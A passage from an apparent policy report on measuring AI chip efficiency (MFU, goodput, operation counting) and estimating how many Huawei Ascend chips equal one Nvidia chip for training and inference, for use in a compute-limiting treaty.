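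Engineers measure tokens per second by timing a run and take the chip's peak performance from its specification. They also have to count the operations per token, and they do not all count them the same way.

### Six operations per weight

Training is usually estimated to take six operations per token for every weight that the token uses. In the forward pass, the token goes through the model's layers and each weight takes part in one multiply-add, which counts as two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, adds four more because it needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other gives the correction to the weights. Inference has no backward pass, so it needs only the two forward-pass operations per weight.

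Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to other tokens in the text, adds arithmetic that involves no weights. Hagemann and colleagues take their formula from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model, and it covers both parts:

operations per token = 6N + 12 × L × h × T

N is the number of weights, L the number of layers, h the width of a layer (how many numbers represent one token) and T the length of the text in tokens. In each layer, the chip compares the token with all T tokens and blends their contents according to the result. This takes 4 × h × T operations, and the backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 12 × h × T per layer. Unlike 6N, the attention term grows with the length of the text.

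For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the weights that each token uses. Such a model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model that has 501.3 billion weights but uses 23.4 billion per token. At six operations per weight, each token takes about 140 billion operations.

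### A worked example

Megatron-LM is Nvidia's software framework for training large models. In 2021 its developers published results for training a model with 18.4 billion weights on 256 A100s, and Hagemann and colleagues calculated the MFU. The model has 40 layers with a width of 6,144. Each training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in 8.93 seconds.

tokens per second = 1,024 × 2,048 ÷ 8.93 = 234,800

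operations per token = 6 × 18.4 billion + 12 × 40 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 116.4 billion

delivered throughput = 234,800 × 116.4 billion = 27.3 PFLOPS

peak = 256 × 312 TFLOPS = 79.9 PFLOPS

MFU = 27.3 ÷ 79.9 = 34.2%

Each A100 therefore delivered about 107 TFLOPS. The developers had published a higher figure for the same run, 135 TFLOPS per chip, or 43% of peak. Their formula for training time uses eight operations per weight instead of six. Eight is the right count if the chips do the forward pass twice, as they often do to save memory, discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. MFU excludes the repeated work. A treaty body that took one country's figure from an eight-operation count and the other's from MFU would favour the first by about a quarter.

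### Losses inside the chip

The first losses occur in the kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured these losses closely in *ForgeTrain*. They had an AI coding agent write new training software for seven pairings of a model and a chip, five on Nvidia's H100 and two on Huawei's Ascend 910, and compared its speed with that of established frameworks, including Megatron-LM and Huawei's MindSpeed.

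On the H100, Nvidia's matrix library ran at 66 to 82% of peak, depending on the shape of the matrices, similar to the 70 to 75% that SemiAnalysis got from its simple matrix test. Attention kernels were slower. Nvidia's reached 48% in the forward pass and 35% in the backward pass. The agent's first version of the backward kernel reached only 16.5%. It reached 45.7% on the same chip after the agent rearranged the data in the chip's fast memory, removed an unnecessary pause, and made other changes.

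Chips also lose time waiting for memory. Some steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers or updating the weights, move a lot of data but do very little arithmetic, so they add almost nothing to the operation count used to calculate MFU. In He and colleagues' profile of a model with half a billion weights, matrix multiplications took 56% of the chip's computing time, attention took 17%, and steps of this kind took the remaining 27%. These time shares and kernel speeds suggest that a single H100 would deliver roughly half its peak before it exchanged any data with another chip.

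Programmers can shorten the wait by merging several steps into one kernel, so that the chip loads the data once. Hagemann and colleagues raised MFU by up to 14 percentage points on A100s with a better kernel for one rescaling step. Part of the gain came because the kernel freed memory, which let them use a more efficient arrangement of chips.

### Losses between chips

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results, and the links between them are much slower than the memory on each chip. Beam ran on Nvidia's GB300 racks, which hold 72 B300 chips each. Each chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second within its rack but only 0.05 terabytes (400 gigabits) per second between racks, so Reflection arranged the work to keep the heaviest traffic inside the racks.

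To save time, software is designed to run the exchange while the arithmetic continues, but this can fail unexpectedly. One of Reflection's rescaling kernels occupied so much of the chip that the communication programs had no room to run. Replacing it with another of Nvidia's kernels shortened each training step by 10%.

Losses tend to grow with cluster size. In *AsyncHZP*, a ByteDance paper, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-weight model on 256, 512 and 1,024 accelerators and got an MFU of 46.3%, 45.6% and 42.2%. They attribute most of the drop to differences in text length, which give some chips more attention work than others, so chips with short texts have to wait. Huawei's framework, MindSpeed, lost more in He and colleagues' trials, where its MFU on a model with about a billion weights fell from 40.2% on two Ascend 910s to 33.6% on 32.

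Pipelining also leaves chips waiting. When a model doesn't fit on one chip, engineers can split its layers among groups of chips, called pipeline stages, and pass the data from one stage to the next. The last stage is idle until the first batch reaches it, and the first stage is idle while the others finish the last batch. With p stages and m batches, each stage works for m of the m + p − 1 time slots.

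Hagemann and colleagues tested a 65-billion-weight model on 128 A100s, and it ran fastest with eight pipeline stages of two chips each. This setup has eight copies of the model, each handling 256 of the 2,048 texts in a step. If a pipeline takes the texts one at a time, every stage works for 256 of 263 time slots and is idle for less than 3% of the time. With batches of four texts, it works for 64 of 71 slots and is idle for 10%. A batch of one gave the best MFU for every model they tested, although the smaller batches also saved memory, which helped in other ways.

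### Failures and restarts

On large clusters, something breaks every few hours. Pretraining, the first stage of Beam's training, ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 chips and had to recover 103 times. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step. The job then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before reaching that speed.

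Reflection tracks these interruptions with a second measure, goodput, which is the share of the run's total time spent on training steps that contribute to the final model. When a job crashes, it restarts from the last saved copy and loses any steps since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a goodput of 77.0% for pretraining, so about five of the 21.9 days were unproductive. The cluster was doing other work for 1.7 of those days. The 103 recoveries would account for only another 0.7 days if each took the median of 9.7 minutes. Longer outages and lost steps presumably took up most of the rest.

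The slow climb after a restart doesn't reduce goodput, because the chips are doing useful steps, only slowly. It reduces MFU instead. In steady running Beam's pretraining had an MFU of 21%, but averaged over all the steps the chips executed, the figure was 18%. Multiplying 18% by the goodput gives the share of peak that went into the finished model over the whole run:

| What the average covers | Share of peak | Delivered per chip |
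|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 21% | 473 TFLOPS |
| All executed steps, including the climbs | 18% | 405 TFLOPS |
| All 21.9 days | 13.9% | 312 TFLOPS |
| All 21.9 days, counting every chip in the racks | 12.3% | 277 TFLOPS |

The last row is there because Reflection used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main job, while an inspector counting chips would find all 72. Reflection kept the other eight as spares and gave them less urgent work, so the racks as a whole delivered somewhat more than the row shows.

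Outsiders can check the third row of the table using the number of tokens in the training run. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens at 140 billion operations each, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than three times the limit on training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Running at peak for 21.9 days, 6,144 chips could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run achieved 12.8% of peak. That is about one percentage point below the figure in the table, which is reasonably close for two such different methods.

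A negotiator could defend any of the four rows. The rows that include stoppages show the throughput the owner got, but they also depend on how well the owner runs the cluster. Reflection relaunched its job with a set of accumulated fixes before the last fifth of the pretraining steps, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, a gain of about a quarter from better operations on the same chips and model. If stoppages counted, a country with poor maintenance would be allowed more chips.

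### How the count changes the result

Reflection leaves attention out of its operation count, which makes little difference for some models and a large difference for others. Reflection puts attention at about 2% of the operations in Beam's pretraining, where each token attends only to tokens in its own document. For the half-billion-weight model, He and colleagues counted operation by operation and found that attention made up 18.8%. Unlike the PaLM formula, their count halves the attention term, because a token in this kind of language model attends only to earlier tokens and so sees half the text on average.

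Their software trained this model on 16 H100s with an MFU of 41.7%. The same run, at the same number of tokens per second, gives three different results:

| Treatment of attention | Operations per token | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.60 billion | 33.8% |
| Halved, because tokens only look back | 3.21 billion | 41.7% |
| In full, as in the PaLM formula | 3.81 billion | 49.5% |

No single factor would correct for leaving attention out of the count, because its share of the operations varies. By He and colleagues' count, attention makes up 6.4% of the operations in a model with eight billion weights and 26.5% in one with 130 million. Longer texts also raise the share. In midtraining, a later stage of Beam's training that taught the model to handle long documents, MFU was 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000. Part of that fall is probably a real loss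 of efficiency, since Bai and colleagues also saw MFU drop, from 49.5% to 33.6%, when they went from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. But Reflection's midtraining figures leave out attention, and the chips may spend much of their time on it when texts are long. Reflection warns against treating such differences in MFU as differences in efficiency unless the operations are counted the same way.

The operation count also depends on which weights are included. Most language models begin with an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The chip looks up each token's list without doing any matrix arithmetic. MiniCPM5 1B, one of the models that He and colleagues trained, has an embedding table of about 200 million weights, and counting them at six operations each would raise its operations per token by 15%. Reflection excludes the table. Hagemann and colleagues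 acknowledge that their large vocabulary may inflate their MFU.

Counting all 501.3 billion of Beam's weights, including those in inactive experts, would multiply its MFU by 21 to about 450%, which is impossible. An error that large is easy to spot, but the same mistake could go unnoticed for a model that uses half its weights per token.

Some of a paper's figures can include recomputed work even when its headline figures exclude it. He and colleagues' attention kernel, the one reported at 45.7%, takes 1.90 milliseconds on ten texts of 4,096 tokens. By their own formula for model operations, that is 362 TFLOPS, or 36.6% of the H100's 989. The ratio of the two percentages is five to four, which matches the kernel's work. It does five matrix multiplications, but the model's mathematics needs only four, and the fifth repeats a calculation from the forward pass. So the paper appears to include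 recomputation for single kernels and exclude it for whole models.

MFU also depends on which peak is used as the denominator. Reflection divides by 2,250 TFLOPS, the dense BF16 peak of the B300 Max-Q, Nvidia's lower-power version of the chip. If a treaty annex rated the chip 10% higher, Beam's 21% would become 19%, although the chip would still deliver 473 TFLOPS. Dividing by a sparse peak instead would halve the MFU. An MFU is therefore useful to a treaty body only if the peak is also reported, because multiplying the two gives the delivered throughput.

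### Reported figures on Nvidia chips

The table below lists MFUs from 2026 and some older ones for historical comparison. The delivered figures use peaks of 2,250 TFLOPS for the B300, 989 for the H100 and 312 for the A100.

| Year | Training run | Chips | MFU | Delivered per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Beam, pretraining, steady running | 6,144 B300s | 21% | 473 TFLOPS |
| 2026 | Beam, pretraining, all executed steps | 6,144 B300s | 18% | 405 TFLOPS |
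| 2026 | Beam, midtraining, up to 32,000 tokens | B300s | 13.7% | 308 TFLOPS |
| 2026 | Beam, midtraining, up to 512,000 tokens | B300s | 7.7% | 173 TFLOPS |
| 2026 | MiniCPM4 8B, Megatron-LM | 8 H100s | 48.7% | 482 TFLOPS |
| 2026 | MiniCPM4 0.5B, Megatron-LM | 16 H100s | 40.3% | 399 TFLOPS |
| 2026 | MiniCPM5 16B, mixture of experts, Megatron-LM | 8 H100s | 23.5% | 232 TFLOPS |
| 2023 (history) | Llama 13B, Hagemann and colleagues | 64 A100s | 70.5% | 220 TFLOPS |
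| 2023 (history) | Llama 65B, Meta | 2,048 A100s | 49.4% | 154 TFLOPS |
| 2021 (history) | Megatron-LM 18B | 256 A100s | 34.2% | 107 TFLOPS |

The highest MFU was measured on the oldest type of chip, in a very short test. Hagemann and colleagues ran ten training steps, dropped the first and averaged the other nine. The average included no failures or restarts. Reflection's 18% is an average over three weeks of pretraining on about a hundred times as many chips.

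The type of model has a large effect on MFU. With the same framework on the same number of H100s, the mixture-of-experts model had about half the MFU of MiniCPM4 8B, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, which then do little arithmetic on them. Beam is also a mixture of experts, so its 21% is closer to the 23.5% in the table than to the figures for dense models. None of the H100 runs used more than 16 chips. Results for the largest American training runs would be more relevant to a treaty, but companies seldom publish MFUs for them.

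### Why a weaker chip can have the higher MFU

MFU is the share of a chip's peak throughput that it uses, so it cannot rank chips with different peaks. Suppose a training step needs 300 trillion operations from each chip, plus half a second of communication during which the chip can do nothing else. A chip with a peak of 300 TFLOPS computes for one second and waits for half a second, so its MFU is 67% and it delivers 200 TFLOPS. A chip four times as fast computes for a quarter of a second and also waits for half a second, so its MFU is 33% but it delivers 400 TFLOPS.

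In practice, a chip can reach a higher MFU than a faster chip and still deliver much less throughput. Because large GPU clusters had become hard to obtain, Bai and colleagues used an accelerator that they do not name, with a peak of a little over 300 TFLOPS in BF16. On a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion weights they reached an MFU of 27.1%, higher than Beam's 21% on B300s. But that is about 81 TFLOPS per chip, and a B300 delivered 473, nearly six times as much. The network partly explains the higher MFU. The unnamed accelerator has 200 gigabits per second of bandwidth between servers and the B300 has 400, so the weaker chip has almost four times the bandwidth per TFLOPS of peak and spends less of its time waiting for data.

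An exchange rate needs the delivered throughput per chip. It equals the peak-based rate multiplied by the ratio of the two MFUs, as in the comparison of the H100 and the Ascend 910C, where assumed MFUs of 45% and 30% raised the rate by half. He and colleagues measured real MFUs for one model, MiniCPM5 1B, on two H100s and on two Ascend 910s:

| Software | H100 | Ascend 910 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
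| Established framework (Megatron-LM or MindSpeed) | 48.5% | 40.2% | 1.21 |
| Software written by the AI agent | 50.8% | 46.4% | 1.09 |

Converting these ratios into an exchange rate requires inferring which Ascend 910 was tested, because He and colleagues publish neither the variant nor the peak they divided by. The kernels their agent wrote for the chip assume 20 matrix cores, which matches the 910B3 and the 910B4 in CSET's analysis. If the chip was a 910B3, with a peak of 313 TFLOPS, one H100 would equal 3.16 Ascends by peak, 3.8 by delivered throughput with the established frameworks, and 3.5 by delivered throughput with the agent's software. If it was a 910B4, with a peak of 287 TFLOPS, the corresponding rates would be 3.4, 4.2 and 3.8. The delivered rate therefore differs by 9% between the two variants, about as much as it differs between the established frameworks and the agent's software.

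These rates come from tests of a small model on two chips of each kind, whereas Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on clusters of thousands of chips. The baseline is also in some doubt. He and colleagues say they applied the same count to the established frameworks, but state in an appendix that they could not verify how MindSpeed calculates the throughput it logs. If MindSpeed uses a coarser count, both the 40.2% and the 3.8 would change.

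Most of these accounting problems disappear if both chips train the same model in the same way. The operations per token are then identical and cancel out of the ratio, whether or not the count includes attention or the embedding table. The chips' peak specifications cancel too. The ratio then depends only on the tokens per second each chip processes, which can be timed without agreeing on how to count operations. If He and colleagues had published tokens per second for MiniCPM5 1B on both chips, readers could have calculated the ratio without knowing which Ascend the team used.

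## Why training and inference give different exchange rates

The MiniCPM5 1B ratios from He and colleagues are for training. The same two chips would have different ratios when answering customers' requests, because training and inference strain different parts of the hardware. Training keeps the arithmetic units busy and sends heavy traffic between chips. Writing an answer keeps the memory busy and leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. Engineers call a job compute-bound if arithmetic limits its speed and memory-bound if the flow of data from memory does. Huawei's best chips come much closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, so they compare better on memory-bound jobs.

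### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt. All the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can load a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the chip has to load the weights again for each token. Training resembles prefill because all the tokens are available from the start, but the chip must also exchange results with thousands of other chips.

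A small calculation shows how far apart the two phases can be. Epoch AI gives the Ascend 950DT a peak of 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's B300 has 13.5 PFLOPS and 8 terabytes a second. Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion weights in 4-bit numbers, which take up 35 gigabytes. At two operations per weight, each token takes 140 billion operations. For one user, the time per token in decode is:

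| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the weights | 35 GB ÷ 4 TB/s = 8.75 ms | 35 GB ÷ 8 TB/s = 4.38 ms |
| Arithmetic at peak | 0.07 ms | 0.01 ms |
| Tokens per second | 114 | 229 |

The B300 generates an answer twice as fast as the 950DT because it has twice the memory bandwidth. Its faster arithmetic barely helps, since even the 950DT's arithmetic units are busy less than 1% of the time. To read a 10,000-token prompt, each chip still loads the weights only once but does 10,000 times as much arithmetic as it does to generate one token. At peak speed, that arithmetic takes the 950DT 0.70 seconds and the B300 0.10 seconds. One B300 therefore equals two 950DTs for generating the answer and 6.75 for reading the prompt.

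Operators rarely serve one user at a time. They group users into batches, so that each load of the weights produces one token for every user in the batch. Larger batches use more of the arithmetic units, and the 950DT runs out of them first:

| Users in the batch | 950DT, tokens per second | B300, tokens per second | 950DTs per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 229 | 2.0 |
| 125 | 14,300 | 28,600 | 2.0 |
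| 250 | 14,300 | 57,100 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 14,300 | 96,400 | 6.75 |

The table leaves out the KV cache, the intermediate results that a chip stores for all the earlier tokens of a conversation and rereads for each new token. If every user's cache took up one gigabyte, the 950DT would need 0.25 milliseconds per token to read it and 0.07 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Adding users would then never make the job compute-bound, and the ratio would stay at 2. Long conversations therefore favour the Ascend, while short ones in large batches favour the B300.

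Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, saw the same shift in real tests of multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens at once and keeps the correct ones. This technique uses idle arithmetic units to get more tokens from each memory read. On AMD's MI355X chip, it multiplied throughput when each user got fast answers, but it tended to reduce throughput in large batches, where the arithmetic units were already busy.

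For some pairs of chips, the choice of measure decides which one looks stronger. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and reduced its arithmetic performance to satisfy US export rules. Huawei claims that its Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR chip, has 2.87 times the H20's FP4 performance, although TechRadar notes that this is hard to verify because Nvidia's chips of that generation do not support FP4 natively. CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026) gives the H20's memory bandwidth as 4 terabytes a second and the Atlas 350's as 1.4. One H20 therefore equals 2.86 Atlas 350s by bandwidth, but about 0.35 by Huawei's FP4 claim.

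### The 60% figure for the Ascend 910C

Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports that tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance. At that rate, 1.67 910Cs would equal one H100. The article credits the figure to DeepSeek researchers without naming a paper, model, number format or batch size. It names only one person, "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin", as the source for a different point, the weak reliability of Chinese chips in long training runs. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* calls the wider reports that DeepSeek used the 910C for inference "thinly sourced".

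The 60% figure is at least plausible given the hardware. The 910C has 76% of the H100's FP16 peak. Its memory bandwidth is 3.2 terabytes a second, which is twice the 950PR's and about 95% of the 3.35 that Nvidia lists for the H100. The 60% is below both ratios, so Huawei's software would have wasted more of its chip's capacity than Nvidia's did. The article predicted that hand-tuned kernels would improve the result. Because the task is unknown and the result may change as the software improves, a treaty could not adopt the 60% without repeating the test.

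### Huawei's CloudMatrix comparison

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives much more detail about Huawei's own tests, run with SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers. The tests used a DeepSeek model on the 384-chip system. Each 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second in prefill, or 4.45 per TFLOPS of peak performance, and generated 1,943 answer tokens a second in decode, or 1.29 per TFLOPS. Both per-TFLOPS rates exceed the published results for DeepSeek's models on Nvidia's H100 and H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China.

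Dividing throughput by efficiency shows that the comparison uses a peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS for both prefill and decode. This is the 910C's peak with 8-bit integers, twice its 752 TFLOPS in FP16. The H800's peak in 8-bit numbers is 1,979 TFLOPS, so a 910C would have to be 1.32 times as efficient to match it chip for chip. An H800 that produced 3.4 tokens per second per TFLOPS in prefill and 0.98 in decode would equal the 910C's throughput despite its lower efficiency. Higher efficiency per TFLOPS therefore does not imply that fewer Ascends than H800s are needed for the same throughput.

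Efficiency per TFLOPS also favours chips with high memory bandwidth relative to their compute. The 910C has about a quarter more bandwidth per 8-bit TFLOPS than the H800, so it should score about a quarter higher in memory-bound decode even with equally good software on both chips.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Huawei and SiliconFlow measured only the Ascends and took the Nvidia results from other people's publications, so the prompts, software and speeds per user differed. The 910C does not support FP8, so the model also ran in a different number format than on the Nvidia chips. Huawei also had a commercial interest in the results because it sells the system it was testing.

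CloudMatrix adds a further complication because it makes up for weak chips by using many of them. Patel and colleagues describe it as a direct competitor to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, and say Huawei's advantage lies in the system as a whole. If the two systems were exactly equal, each Nvidia chip would count as 5.3 Ascends, a ratio that no test of single chips would produce.

### DeepSeek's production figures

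The most useful inference data so far appeared on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT, along with operating figures from a peak period that afternoon. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the figures cover two hours and that the code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. DeepSeek compared the 950DT with "a certain competitor". HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that the industry takes this to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, which pairs B200 chips with an Nvidia processor.

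The table combines HK01's figures with the hardware and prefill figures in TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell chip | Ascends per Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP8 | 17% of a GB200's | 100% | 5.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.0 |
| Prompt tokens read per second | 26,030 | 77,740 | 3.0 |
| Output speed for each user | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s | 1.7 |
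| Revenue per chip per hour | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 2.7 |

Output speed per user reflects the user's experience but doesn't measure a chip's throughput, because it ignores how many users each chip serves. Two accounts of decode throughput per chip disagree. World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* cites a Deutsche Bank report that put the 950DT at about 42% of Blackwell, or 2.4 Ascends per Nvidia chip. TecnoAndroid puts it at about 30%, or 3.3 Ascends per Nvidia chip, when both chips serve each user at the same speed. That equal-speed condition probably explains the difference, because in production the Ascends served each user more slowly, which lets a chip handle bigger batches and produce more tokens in total.

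The bandwidth calculation only partly fits these results. The 950DT has 50% of the Nvidia chip's bandwidth, but its relative decode speed was lower than that. In prefill it reached a third of the Nvidia chip's rate with only 17% of its peak arithmetic, so it processed about twice as many prompt tokens per peak FP8 operation. TecnoAndroid's account doesn't explain why. The Blackwell chips may have been limited by something other than arithmetic, as fast chips often are. Nvidia's advantage was similar in prefill and decode, and much smaller than its advantage in peak arithmetic.

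In this case a peak-based rule would be more generous to the Ascend's owner, allowing 5.9 Ascends for each Blackwell, while the delivered rate for serving V4.1 Flash would allow 2.4 to 3.3. The peak-based rule was less generous in the worked example with assumed MFUs of 45% and 30%. It is also less generous for the 910C, where the 60% figure gives a delivered rate of 1.67 to one, above the peak-based 1.32.

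DeepSeek chose a workload that suits Huawei. Requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, but 97.2% of the input came from the cache, so the chips had to read only about 2,700 new tokens per request. An operator whose users sent fresh documents would have to read up to 36 times as much. By DeepSeek's figures, this would not change the ratio much, since the ratio is 3.0 for reading and 2.7 for total revenue. But the revenue ratio depends on DeepSeek's off-peak prices for cached input, new input and output, so the same chips doing the same work would have a different ratio under a different price list.

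TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek also designed V4.1 Flash around Huawei's hardware, using its fast optical links to spread the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32. Shan and Patel describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek cannot get elsewhere and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful. DeepSeek has reason to want Huawei's chips to look good. Outsiders will also have trouble reproducing the figures, since DeepSeek has not released its cache manager or the scheduler that divides prefill and decode between chips.

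### What independent testers have measured

SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, InferenceX, could provide the missing check. It tests open models on many chips and plots throughput per chip against speed per user, so readers can compare chips at the same speed. A newer part, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing code, including their pauses and cache reuse. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that a fixed replay recipe makes results from different chips and software comparable.

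As of November 2026, SemiAnalysis had apparently not published a comparison of Ascend and Nvidia chips on this benchmark. In June, Shan and colleagues wrote that they had Huawei's performance numbers for DeepSeek V4 and planned a like-for-like test against Nvidia's H200 and B200 with the same test program. None of SemiAnalysis's headlines from 5 October to 12 November mentions such a comparison. The June article does include a recording of three decode steps of V4 Flash on the 950DT. It shows Huawei's software running communication and arithmetic at the same time, as a well-tuned system should, but it doesn't give a throughput to compare with Nvidia's. Shan and Patel's microbenchmarks of the 950PR don't give one either, because they measure only parts of the chip.

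In the June article, Huawei reports the time per decode step instead of the time per token. With multi-token prediction, a step may produce one token or several, depending on how predictable the text is, and Huawei leaves users to multiply by their own average number of tokens per step. Shan and colleagues call this an elegant solution. In a treaty test, however, two honest laboratories could measure the same step time and report different throughputs because they used different texts.

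### Training runs on Ascend

The evidence on training is thinner. In August 2025 the press reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a training run for R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* cites these reports in arguing that Chinese chips cannot match Nvidia's in pretraining, but they give no measured ratio. Under a rule based on finished runs, no number of Ascends would have equalled one Nvidia chip, because the run was never completed. A test that timed a few hundred steps between failures could have found an ordinary ratio for the same cluster.

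Other developers have since reported completing large training runs on Chinese chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its 1.6-trillion-weight LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, checked whether the claim was feasible. LongCat uses an average of 48 billion weights per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so at six operations per weight the run took about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, which rules out the 910C and the 950 series and suggests the older 910B or something similar.

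The account is consistent, but it does not give an exchange rate. Meituan did not disclose how long the run took, how much of the chips' peak performance it used or how much time it lost to failures. To estimate that the run took 33 days, Cunningham had to assume an MFU of 30%, the figure Huawei reported for its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascends.

Few developers publish even that much. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform as of early May 2026. Among notable laboratories, only Zhipu AI had documented training on Ascend. A treaty body could not obtain a measured training ratio from published reports.

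Training also includes post-training, in which developers refine the model's behaviour after pretraining. Much of this work is generating and scoring large numbers of answers, so its demands on the hardware are close to those of inference. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the model's weights, which is more demanding than generating answers. Still, success in post-training is weak evidence of how the chips would perform in pretraining, where tens of thousands of them must stay synchronized for weeks.

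### The August 2026 estimates and the founder's 4 to 1

According to a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. Liang has access to both kinds of chip, but he was trying to raise money from the investors. He apparently did not specify a workload or explain how he arrived at this four-to-one ratio.

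Cunningham tested the remark against his own estimates in August. He compared the 950DT with the GB300, which contains the B300 chip, and got three ranges:

- about 2 to 1 on memory capacity and bandwidth
- about 3 to 5 to 1 on raw compute and delivered inference
- about 8 to 10 to 1 on delivered frontier training

The memory range and the raw compute figure come from specifications. The delivered figures are estimates that Cunningham modelled from hardware specifications and assumptions about efficiency. He concluded that four to one is a reasonable planning ratio for inference on software tuned for Ascend, but not for training frontier models. The ratio also depends on the Ascend generation. He estimated that 16,000 of the older 910Cs would equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips in full precision, or about three to one, while it would take 4.5 to 5.1 chips from the 950 series to match one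 Blackwell.

For inference, Cunningham's model gives 2.9 to 3.3 Ascends per GB300. The estimate has held up fairly well, since DeepSeek's figures four months later gave 2.4 to 3.3 for the most similar comparison. He also checked it against InferenceX, where a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. He estimated that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or 190 to 300 million per chip. That implies 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends per GB300, slightly more than the three to five he reports. This compares a measured Nvidia result with a modelled Ascend one, and he cautions that the test favoured Nvidia because it used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips.

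His training range rests on weaker ground. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for a pretraining run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and that 50,000 GB300s could "theoretically" do it in around five. The throughput per chip follows:

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 chips × 49 days) = 113 TFLOPS per 950DT

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 chips × 5 days) = 1,110 TFLOPS per GB300

The Nvidia figure looks high. Reflection's B300s delivered 473 TFLOPS each in steady running and 312 over all of Beam's pretraining. With those figures, the ratio would be 4.2 or 2.8 to one instead of nearly ten. The largest American laboratories may well get higher throughput from their chips than Reflection did, and training in FP8 would also raise it.

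The Ascend figure is no more certain. It equals 30% of a 500-TFLOPS FP16 peak, less a quarter for time lost to interruptions, and the 30% is again Huawei's result for Pangu Ultra. Cunningham gives a range of 33 to 146 days for the Ascend run. If the GB300 run is held at five days, the ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 29.

Raw compute alone gives about five to one. For the rate to reach eight or ten to one, the GB300 must use 1.6 to 2 times as much of its peak as the Ascend does. He et al. measured a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2 on two chips of each kind. The gap could easily be wider on a large cluster, since Huawei's framework lost efficiency as He et al. added chips, but nobody has published a run of the same model on thousands of both. Deutsche Bank, as cited by World Journal, agrees with Cunningham on the direction and expects large-scale pretraining in China to keep depending on foreign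 chips.

### Ratios by workload

The table gives the number of Ascends that equal one Nvidia chip. Rows for the H100 cannot be compared directly with rows for the B300 or other Blackwell chips, which are several times as powerful.

| Workload or measure | Chips | Ascends per Nvidia chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 950DT and B300 | 2.0 | Specifications |
| Peak arithmetic in FP4 | 950DT and B300 | 6.75 | Specifications |
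| Writing answers | 950DT and Blackwell | 2.4 to 3.3 | DeepSeek's figures, through press reports |
| Reading prompts | 950DT and Blackwell | 3.0 | DeepSeek's figures, through a press report |
| Inference overall | 950DT and GB300 | 2.9 to 3.3 | Modelled by Cunningham |
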